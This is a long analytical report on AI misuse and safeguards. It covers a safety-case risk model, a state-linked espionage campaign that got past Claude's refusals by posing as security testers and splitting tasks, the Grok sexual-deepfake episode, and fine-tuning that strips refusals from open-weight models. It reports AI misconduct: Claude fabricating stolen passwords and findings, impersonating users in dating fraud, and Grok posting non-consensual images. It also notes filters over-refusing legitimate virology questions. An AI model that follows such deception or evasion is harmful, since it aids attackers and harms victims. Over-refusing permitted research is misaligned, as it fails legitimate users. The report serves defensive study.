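| Gather evidence that they work | Used red-teaming and trials, partly on earlier classifiers |
| Plan further tests after release | Set up rewards, monitoring and a review at least once a year |
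| Argue whether all this is enough | Compared seven ways of getting help, mostly without probabilities |

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) try to quantify how much safeguards hinder misuse. Their hypothetical developer gives a red team a set of harmful requests and records how long the team takes to get each one answered. The developer adds the time a real user would lose to account bans, then estimates how much the total delay would reduce an attacker's chance of success.

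Suppose ten novices a year each spend 100 days trying to cause a disaster that would cost $1 billion. Each has a 1% chance of succeeding without an AI assistant and a 2.5% chance with an unprotected one. The unprotected assistant therefore adds $150 million a year to expected losses (10 × $1 billion × 1.5%).

Now suppose an attacker needs one answer a day, and the red team's results suggest that getting past the safeguards takes an extra day each time. After 100 days, the attacker has got only as far as someone with an unprotected assistant would in 50. Clymer and colleagues write this as:

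p_protected(r/Q + E) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here p is the chance of success after a given time, r is the number of answers, Q is the number of answers an attacker would use per day, and E is the time lost to the safeguards. In the example, r is 50, Q is 1 and E is 50 days. If 1.3% of people with an unprotected assistant would succeed by day 50, the protected assistant adds $30 million a year, so a developer with a limit of $50 million could release it. The full model also averages over how long different attackers keep trying.

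The developer keeps testing after release and promises to fix any problem within a month. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless, but the risk took three months to exceed the limit because attackers needed time to use the model's help. A month would be soon enough in that case, but far too slow for a harm that takes a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave such harms as an open problem.

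The method's weakest inputs are its guesses about attackers. It assumes the number of attempts stays the same. If the assistant made an attack look manageable and 20 people tried instead of ten, the protected assistant would add $160 million a year in losses, more than three times the limit. The success rates are just as uncertain. Without safeguards, multiplying the 1% baseline by the range from the Active Site trial gives a result between $26 million less in losses and $162 million more. That range describes single laboratory tasks and may not apply to a whole attack, but there is little better evidence.

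The case also assumes that red-team members are, on average, better at getting past safeguards than novice attackers, but a novice can copy a method that one expert has posted online. Clymer and colleagues respond by letting the red team search for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets. This works only if the developer can find the same jailbreaks that attackers find.

They call their calculation a toy model and recommend cautious estimates, but warn that too much caution would lead to constant false alarms. The calculation cannot prove that a model is safe, but it requires a developer to write down the assumptions that Anthropic left unstated when it wrote "unlikely", so that other people can challenge them.

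### Biologists who get blocked

Vaccine researchers and attackers may need some of the same information. Most users never ask about viruses, so when a filter blocks 0.38% more of all traffic, the refusals may fall heavily on the few who do. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found that its classifiers blocked either the question or the model's answer for 72.3% of the questions in a virology test, although the test's writers had left out clearly hazardous information. In the retraining experiment, false alarms on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

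Anthropic's main reply is to exempt some customers from the filters. It checks that an organisation is legitimate, protects its systems and has followed the usage policy, then continues to monitor its activity. Anthropic also expects training on more examples of harmless advanced biology to reduce false alarms. Refusals later fell to 0.05% of all traffic, which suggests progress but doesn't show how many biologists are still affected.

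Vetting suits a large drug company better than a student or a small laboratory, because Anthropic offers it to organisations it already has a relationship with. Each exempted account also becomes a target for theft. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence but leaves open whether its safeguards can prevent misuse and still support useful research. A fair test would measure how often the filters block practising biologists as well as red teams.

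## Hacking and fraud: finding misuse after release

Hacking and fraud happen often enough for developers to study real cases. When a company hosts its own model, it can record people's requests, and investigators can search those records for misuse. This may catch people who got past the company's filters, although they may already have done some harm by then.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

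In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations' computers. Two months later, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

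The hackers built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. These copies mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as starting a break-in or taking particular data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

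Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. It based the estimate on activity patterns, including bursts of several operations per second, which is too fast for someone typing instructions. The estimate doesn't measure how much each contribution mattered. Someone who picks the victim and approves the break-in may do 10% of the work but make most of the important decisions.

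The hackers got past Claude's refusals by saying they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Each job also looked legitimate on its own. The sustained activity eventually exposed them, but Anthropic acknowledges that the deception worked long enough for them to start the campaign.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for hacking and began developing ways to detect such attacks earlier. The hackers had to check Claude's results because it sometimes made them up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries.

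Outsiders could verify very little of this. The Stack quoted a security consultant who complained that Anthropic hadn't published any indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations can use to check whether the same hackers have attacked them. Dan Tentler, cofounder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that other experts questioned how autonomous the operation was. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that he couldn't disclose all the evidence pointing to China.

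Anthropic staff later gave more detail in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). They reported that the campaign used 30 recognised hacking techniques, about as many as each of dozens of accounts they rated medium-risk. They think it stood out because the hackers' software let Claude carry out one stage after another by itself. This detail comes from the same company, so the doubts about who was responsible and about the exact percentage remain. GPT-6 Astra's later results in OpenAI's hacking tests make it easier to believe that a model could do this kind of work.

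### How misuse has changed since 2024

Misuse looked quite different a few years ago. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), by researchers mostly from Google DeepMind and its sister company Jigsaw, analysed about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Most required little technical skill. People commonly used easily available tools to imitate someone or fabricate evidence, often to influence public opinion, commit fraud or make money.

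The sample contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. A fake video of a politician can easily make the news, while a victim of malware may never learn that a model helped write it. Developers' records have a different bias, because they can show someone writing malware but often not what happened to the victims. Some of the apparent change since 2024 could therefore come from using different sources.

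Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, but those accounts tended to have the highest risk scores. The share of accounts rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

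This increase is less certain than it looks. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The scores also rely partly on Anthropic's classifiers and on Claude's assessment of each user's skill.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they show what some people managed to do but not what typical misuse looks like.

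| Who | What they used Claude for | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Running phishing campaigns and rebuilding malware after security products detected it | More than 20 targeted organisations |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Espionage and a continuous search for unknown software flaws | About 50 targeted organisations |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Stealing data for extortion | About 200 customers' data from one software company |
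| A lone French-speaking activist | Breaking into websites connected with European politics | About 140,000 records from one campaign platform |
| A Chinese app studio | Building dating apps and playing the people on them | More than 4,700 invented people and at least 25,000 users in two weeks |

The dating apps show what a model can add to an old kind of fraud. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or up to 94 for each user. The studio also hired real people for video calls, which Claude could not make. It mixed their profiles with the invented ones, and users had no way to tell them apart.

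OpenAI and Google have mostly described AI as a way for malicious actors to speed up existing work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), for example, describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work more efficiently and make fewer errors. The cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) include romance scams and covert influence operations. OpenAI found that such groups typically combined AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes used more than one model.

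In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also described attackers using AI to work more productively on tasks such as researching targets and developing malware. By May, the group was describing attackers' use of AI as "industrial scale". It had also found, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. A zero-day exploit is a way to attack software through a flaw its maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks that finding it may have prevented this.

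One heading in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) sums up Anthropic's cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". This fairly describes the methods, since human hackers found unknown flaws long before language models existed. But for the person using the model, a large enough gain in speed can amount to a new ability. Someone who would probably never attempt an attack that takes one person ten years might attempt it if a model cut the time to a month.

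It is hard to tell from the companies' records how often this happens. Anthropic says several of these campaigns would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier. That is a judgement by its investigators, who can see what the attackers did with Claude but not what they would have achieved without it. The laboratory trials in biology had a comparison group for this reason, but nobody has one for real criminals.

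### From an automated flag to a ban

Monitoring usually starts with software. Classifiers like those for biological weapons check requests and answers, while other programs might flag accounts that send requests all night or share a network address with accounts the company has already banned. On its most capable models, Anthropic immediately blocks some requests, such as those for help with ransomware.

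Investigators then look at the whole account, because a single conversation may seem harmless. In the dating-app case, the instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app. The fraud was much clearer from the studio's technical documents, which described a feature that activated only while an app store was reviewing the app.

If the investigators conclude that someone has broken the rules, the company bans the account and looks for others that belong to the same people. It may also warn victims, the authorities and other companies. Anthropic told other AI developers about the dating apps because the studio used their models for tasks such as making profile pictures. It also gave Apple and Google details that could help them find the apps in their stores. Developers also use what they have learned to update their automated checks.

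Banned users often come back. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries hidden access to Claude, partly for work on dangerous viruses. The operator regained access within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities. A ban also can't undo finished work. A consultant used Claude to build Mali's state intelligence service a surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account.

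### False alarms, missed cases and privacy

Even an accurate filter produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, and hackers use 1,000 of them. If its filter flags 90% of the hackers and 0.1% of everyone else, it flags 900 hackers and about 10,000 innocent users. If the company banned every flagged account, it would ban about 11 innocent users for each hacker.

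Human reviewers reduce this problem but also make mistakes. If they clear 99% of the innocent users they review and 10% of the hackers, the company bans about 100innocent people and 810 hackers, while the other 190 hackers keep their accounts. Guru and colleagues don't report how many accounts Anthropic banned by mistake, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers.

In many missed cases, the user split the work into harmless-looking pieces. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the same user spread the work over several smaller sessions.

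A developer can also detect an attack and still blame the wrong customer. Criminals steal API keys, the codes that a customer's software uses to identify itself to the developer. The French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month, mixing the attack requests with those of the keys' owners. Cancelling a stolen key stops the attacker but may also interrupt the owner's business.

Monitoring also reduces the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. Investigators can't search conversations that the company hasn't kept, so more thorough monitoring means storing more private material. In the dating-app case, Anthropic's sample included conversations in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. These users thought they were writing to a possible partner and had no reason to expect an AI company to read their messages. Governments may also want stored conversations,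 and Anthropic reports twice a year on government requests for user data.

Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the developer doesn't keep their conversations. This can protect a law firm's clients, but it can also hide misuse. The virus researchers' platform used such a service to conceal its content. As a compromise, developers could keep only flagged conversations, but investigators who later discovered a new warning sign couldn't search the rest for it. Anthropic argues that access to its models' most advanced biological abilities should require some data retention and checks on who the user is.

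### Access for security professionals

A security tester and a criminal may ask a model for the same help. The main difference is whether the owner of the computer system has agreed to the test, which the model usually can't verify. If a developer blocks all such requests, it also blocks people trying to find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets people who defend computer systems keep using its models for some of the work it otherwise restricts. Guru and colleagues don't explain who qualifies or how Anthropic checks applicants. A useful check would probably have to cover the applicant's identity, their employer, and permission from the system's owner for each test.

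A professional record is not enough to vet an applicant. One extortionist claimed to have earned rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies he had broken into. One of the undergraduates in the Chinese-speaking group had interned at a security company. Both might have looked like ordinary security researchers on an application form.

Developers can also limit access to a whole model. Guru and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview as nearly as good as the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic is studying its most capable model's hacking abilities so that it can design safeguards before a wider release. In September 2026, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 were still not available to the general public. OpenAI's early limits on GPT-6 Astra were looser because they covered only advanced hacking work.

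Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of its Mythos models or of Claude Fable, which the public can use with stronger safeguards. The Mythos result may reflect how few people have access. There is better evidence for Fable's safeguards, which appear to have worked, although they moved the problem to other models. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

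A restricted model also attracts thieves, who may target the outside companies that have access to it. One criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days while trying to access an unreleased Claude model. It failed to access the model but stole API keys from at least one company.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, as Greig (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. North Korea denies this, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

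The hackers used Binance's own AI. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that this was the only new part of the attack and that no other step required a model.

| Date | What happened | What a model developer might have seen |
|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer downloaded a tampered programming tool | Nothing |
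| September | A fake recruiter gave another engineer a coding test that contained malware | Requests for help with the deception, but only if the hackers used a hosted model |
| 20 October | The hackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over two developers' systems | Requests from Binance's own account, but only if the tool used a hosted model |
| 29 October | The hackers used stolen credentials to empty Binance's wallets | Nothing |

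AI also played a small part in the first step. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the engineer clicked on a malicious advertisement while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. A model developer could not have caught this by monitoring accounts.

The best opportunity was on 20 October, nine days before the theft. If Binance ran the model on its own servers, the developer would have seen nothing. If Binance's tool sent requests to a hosted model, they would have come from an established customer whose engineers have good reasons to work on wallet software and manage computers. A sudden change in behaviour might still have triggered a flag, but a ban would have cut off the victim, so calling Binance's security team would have been better.

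Binance was in a much better position to notice the problem. It could check which computer the requests came from and whether that engineer was supposed to have access to the other developers' systems. It could also have limited what the AI tool was able to do, or required a second person to approve risky actions.

Segal recommends running unfamiliar code only on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. He also thinks companies should promise in advance not to punish employees who report that they ran something dangerous while looking for another job. Otherwise, someone who becomes suspicious after a fake interview has a good reason to keep quiet.

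## Sexual images of real people: the Grok case

In the winter of 2025–26, people on the social network X misused the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people. Users replied to photos of women and children and asked Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the altered pictures from its own public account. Grok's developer was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned X at the time. The company now belongs to SpaceX and calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence.

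### What happened

In August 2025 xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, according to TechSpot. In December it gave all users tools to generate and edit images. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. In a *New York Times* investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from then, about 14 times as many.

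X first limited image creation on 8 January, allowing only paying users to use the feature on Grok's account. The number of images fell sharply. But The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that non-paying users could still edit photos, including to undress people, and Futurism noted that the web version still made explicit pictures for free.

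On 14 January the company said it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's X account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) describes a narrower promise that applied only where such images are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Users of the separate Grok app and website could still make sexual images in private.

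Five months later, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. People were also openly sharing ways around the limits, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Old pictures still online show that takedown failed, but they don't prove that Grok would still make new ones.

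Most of this evidence comes from reporters. A better test would be to send the same requests before and after each change, on X, in the app and on the website. Still, the reports are fairly consistent: each limit helped mainly in the places and with the kinds of clothing it covered.

### How many images

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in Grok's images and another to find sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample instead. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the Center's detailed results. Computer Weekly reports an earlier count by another research group, AI Forensics.

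| Who counted | What they examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 525,000 images that Grok posted on 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 of the 4.6 million images from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million in 11 days |
| AI Forensics | Images from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, 25 December to 1 January | People in "minimal attire" | 53%, of which 81% showed people who appeared to be women |

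The first two results differ mostly because the researchers counted different things. The *Times* counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure, while the Center included men and children. The Center also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its total includes some fairly mild pictures. Musk sued the Center in 2023 over earlier research on X, and a court dismissed the case, though an appeal was pending in January. The *Times*'s separate analysis also produced a figure in the millions, which makes the Center's estimate easier to trust.

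The number of children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which suggests about 23,000 across all the images. With only 101 cases, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and it is often hard to tell from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19. The Center's definition also included swimwear, so some of the images may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, although Vergnolle (2026) applies that term to all 23,000 in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. However, Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks abuse images, said people had used Grok's app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

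None of these estimates gives the number of victims. Some people appeared in many pictures, and a few users may have edited photos of themselves.

### Why this differs from weapons and hacking

Someone trying to make a biological weapon has to complete a long series of steps and can fail at any of them, whereas a Grok user only had to find a photo and type a sentence. Grok then published the picture itself, and the victim might see it within minutes, along with everyone who followed the conversation.

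A safeguard against sexual images of real people has to be very reliable, because a single failure is enough to harm someone. An occasional failure may not matter much for biological weapons if making one takes dozens of answers, as Anthropic assumes. If users made three million requests for sexual images and a filter stopped 99% of them, Grok would still produce 30,000 pictures. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

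It also changes what developers need to test. Tools for undressing people in photos already existed, so a test of Grok's image editing might have found little that a skilled person couldn't do with other software. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, argues that no earlier tool was as easy to use as Grok or built into a large social network. Most of the marginal risk came from xAI releasing the feature for free on a network with photos of millions of people. Fixing Grok would not remove the whole problem, though. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh describes other AI-generated sexual images on the network and says that X blocked research into them.

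### What xAI could have foreseen

NIST's draft guideline had already listed this kind of misuse in January 2025. xAI knew about at least part of the problem, since its acceptable use policy prohibited sexualising children, according to Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026).

NIST's threat profile format would have fitted this misuse easily. The task is to turn an ordinary photo into a sexual one without the person's consent. The actor is anyone with an X account, such as a classmate, a former partner or a stranger. The user replies to a photo, Grok posts the result, and other people copy it. Before launch, xAI could have tried a few hundred such requests on photos of adults who had agreed to take part. Testing with children's photos is harder because making the images can itself be a crime, but a model that reliably refuses to undress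 any real person would also refuse most requests involving children.

The size of the surge in sexual images was harder to predict because it followed a post by the company's owner. This uncertainty is a good reason to start with a small group of users, as NIST recommends when a developer is unsure of the risk.

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires X, as a very large platform, to assess and reduce the risks of its services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents, reported by the *Washington Post*, that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. Virginia's attorney general, who is suing the company, quotes published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent" and that "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily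 mean underage.

### Whether xAI's framework covered it

xAI updated its safety framework on 30 December 2025, one day before requests soared. In it, xAI (2025) covers malicious use and loss of control, with a particular focus on catastrophes as California law defines them. Its filters look for requests about weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism. Its only numerical limit for misuse is that a model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The framework doesn't mention sexual images.

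Its closest provision is a "basic refusal policy", under which models should decline requests that show clear intent to commit crimes with a risk of severe harm to others. This could reasonably include requests for sexual images of children, and perhaps of adults where making them is a crime. But xAI set no test or limit that would show whether Grok followed the policy in such cases.

xAI also presented Grok's public account as a safety advantage, because staff could watch how people used it and respond rapidly. In this case the pictures were public from the start, yet eight days passed between Musk's post and the first restriction.

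xAI's August 2025 framework focused on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage (xAI, 2025). After the episode, xAI (2026) published a new framework with four main areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It mentions harm to fundamental rights and leaves room for other risks, and a serious incident can lead to a new assessment, but sexual images are still not a main area. xAI could probably have met every numerical limit in the 2025 framework throughout the episode, so California's requirement that developers follow their frameworks would have done little to prevent it.

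### Measures and the evidence for them

Developers can remove known abuse images from their training data, so that a model doesn't learn from or reproduce them. This would probably not have prevented most of Grok's pictures, because a model can combine what it has learned from ordinary photos and legal adult nudity. In its data disclosure, xAI says that it cleans its datasets but not whether it removes abuse images. A survivor of child abuse alleges in a California lawsuit that Grok used real images of her abuse to generate new ones, according to OECD's *xAI's Grok AI Accused of Generating Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), but this has not been proven.

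Hash matching is one way to find copies of known images. A program calculates a short code, or hash, from each picture and compares it with the hashes of pictures that investigators have already identified. Some hashes still match after someone resizes or slightly changes the picture. A picture that Grok has just made has no hash on record, so the method can only stop further copies after somebody has reported the first one.

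Refusing to edit photos of real people is a more direct approach. Virginia says in its lawsuit that most major developers already prevent their products from making sexualised images. The January limit on X is some evidence that refusals work, since Grok mostly stopped producing bikini images there, but the leotards suggest that the rule was too narrow. A developer could instead treat every uploaded photo as showing a real person and refuse any edit that removes clothing. This would block some harmless requests, such as those from a swimwear shop that has a model's permission, but that seems much less harmful than blocking biologists or security testers.

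Output classifiers can screen generated images as well as text. The *Times* sorted half a million of Grok's images with two AI models that were apparently available to outsiders, which suggests that xAI could have screened the images in a similar way before posting them. But the *Times* doesn't give an error rate, and a classifier can't determine from an image whether the person in it consented.

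Limits on accounts reduce the number of users and can make them easier to identify. The paywall cut the number of images, but Virginia argues in its lawsuit that it also "made that generation profitable". Limits by country are weaker because the user and the victim may live in different countries. Someone in a country without a relevant law could edit a British woman's photo and send it to her colleagues in London.

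Reporting and takedown can limit the damage after a picture exists. xAI sends tips about child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to the center, more than 90% of xAI's tips lack key information and are unusable. Sending more tips would therefore help little unless xAI made them more complete.

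### Regulators, lawsuits and xAI's defence

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans in January. Other authorities opened investigations, most of which were still running in early December 2026.

| Authority | What it did | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January | No finding yet |
| European Commission | Began investigating under the Digital Services Act | No decision yet |
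| Canada's privacy commissioner | Found in June that X and xAI had broken privacy law | The commissioner lacks the power to enforce the finding |
| Virginia and Oregon | Sued under consumer protection laws on 23 November | Cases just beginning |
| New Mexico | Sued Musk personally as well as his companies on 1 December | Case just beginning |

Ofcom has narrowed its case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, because X fixed a separate problem with age checks on pornography (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The regulator can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to block a site. In September, Ofcom (2026) also warned technology companies generally that they had only weeks left to put measures against illegal intimate images in place.

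The Canadian case has gone furthest. *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) concludes that xAI launched the tool without proper safeguards or enough thought about privacy. According to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*, the company accepted some of the commissioner's recommendations, but he found that the violation was continuing. IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* reports that he has asked for stronger powers. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reads the decision as a warning that developers may be responsible for foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses.

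The American states rely on consumer protection law. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that Virginia accuses Musk's companies of misleading people about their safeguards and wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. The total would be $25 million if the court counted 10,000 violations, but it depends on what the court counts as one. New Mexico alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that the companies ignored years of warnings, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

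The company blames its users. In November it said they had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively" to get around its safeguards, and that it had acted promptly to tighten those safeguards. It has sued at least three users in federal court. Blaming users fits some of the later cases, in which people traded ways around the limits, but it fits poorly with the first days of January, when users asked for the images in public and Grok's account posted them.

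An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs it and would rather the Commission enforced the Digital Services Act, since a regulator that can't act on child sexual abuse material will struggle with disinformation or addictive design. The ban could still help with pictures people make privately in a separate app, where there may be no social network for the Commission to regulate.

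## Models with downloadable weights

In the last three cases, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI hosted the models themselves, so they could add filters, ban users or switch off a feature after something went wrong. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of this control, because anyone can then run the model on their own computer, retrain it and share the result.

### What a developer gives up

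The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, describes this loss as permanent.

| Safeguard | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and account bans | Gone for private copies, because the developer never sees the requests |
| Filters on requests and answers | Gone for private copies, though a company that hosts the model can run its own |
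| Recall | Gone; the developer can publish a better version, but the old one keeps working |
| Training the model to refuse | Still there in the downloaded file, but often easy to reverse |
| Removing dangerous material before training | Still there, unless someone teaches the model what it missed |
| Training that resists later changes | Still there, but weak so far |
| Staged release | Useful only until the weights are out |
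| Protections outside the model | Unaffected; software makers can still fix flaws, and DNA companies can still check orders |

Hosting companies can still apply some of these safeguards. The largest open models need far more computing power than a laptop has, so many people use them through a host, which could screen requests. But an attacker can look for a host that doesn't, or rent the hardware and run the model themselves.

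### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker will modify that version.

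OpenAI simulated a skilled team with at least $1 million to spend on computing power but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. It applied its own training methods to the larger of the two gpt-oss models and produced one version that almost never refused requests and had lost none of its general ability. It then trained the model further in biology, with a web browser and specialist material, and separately in hacking, with 264 challenges from security competitions. OpenAI did not release these versions.

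The comparison models were o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold, and three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Tests | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the best, but often by little |
| Biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About the same on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
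| Hacking tests | No better on any | Not compared |

The hacking training barely helped. On simulated networks, every model failed every time unless it got hints. Most failures came from general mistakes, such as wasting time or abandoning a good approach too early.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions OpenAI had to settle before release. The first was whether an attacker could train the model to reach High capability. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach that level even with OpenAI's best training. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

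Testing gpt-oss after harmful training gives much better evidence than a refusal rate. The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because those models did not get the same training. The estimate of what an attacker could achieve is less certain. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small datasets and simple software tools, and they note that more elaborate ones might have improved the model's performance. Attackers will also have better methods in later years, and they can apply them to the same weights. OpenAI can reassess a hosted model and change its safeguards as methods improve, but its August 2025 assessment of gpt-oss had to be good enough for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

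Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that small increases can also add up. If every developer may release a model that scores up to three points above the best open one, ten successive releases could raise the best score by 30 points. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk too. In biology, the absolute limit was already close, since OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT agent as High a month earlier.

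OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss. This seems to have had little effect, because the model scored about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without the cut.

### Filtering biology out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested much more thorough filtering. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some models were trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, between 8% and 9% of the total. A milder one used a classifier to keep some of them in the last part of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

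The researchers measured the effect of filtering with questions about biology that is fairly harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. The filtered models did no better than chance when they couldn't compare a list of possible answers.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models showed substantial resistance through 10,000 training steps (small adjustments to the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had usually failed within a few dozen to several hundred steps. Retraining on harmless text also broke some of those safeguards, but it had no such effect on the filtered models.

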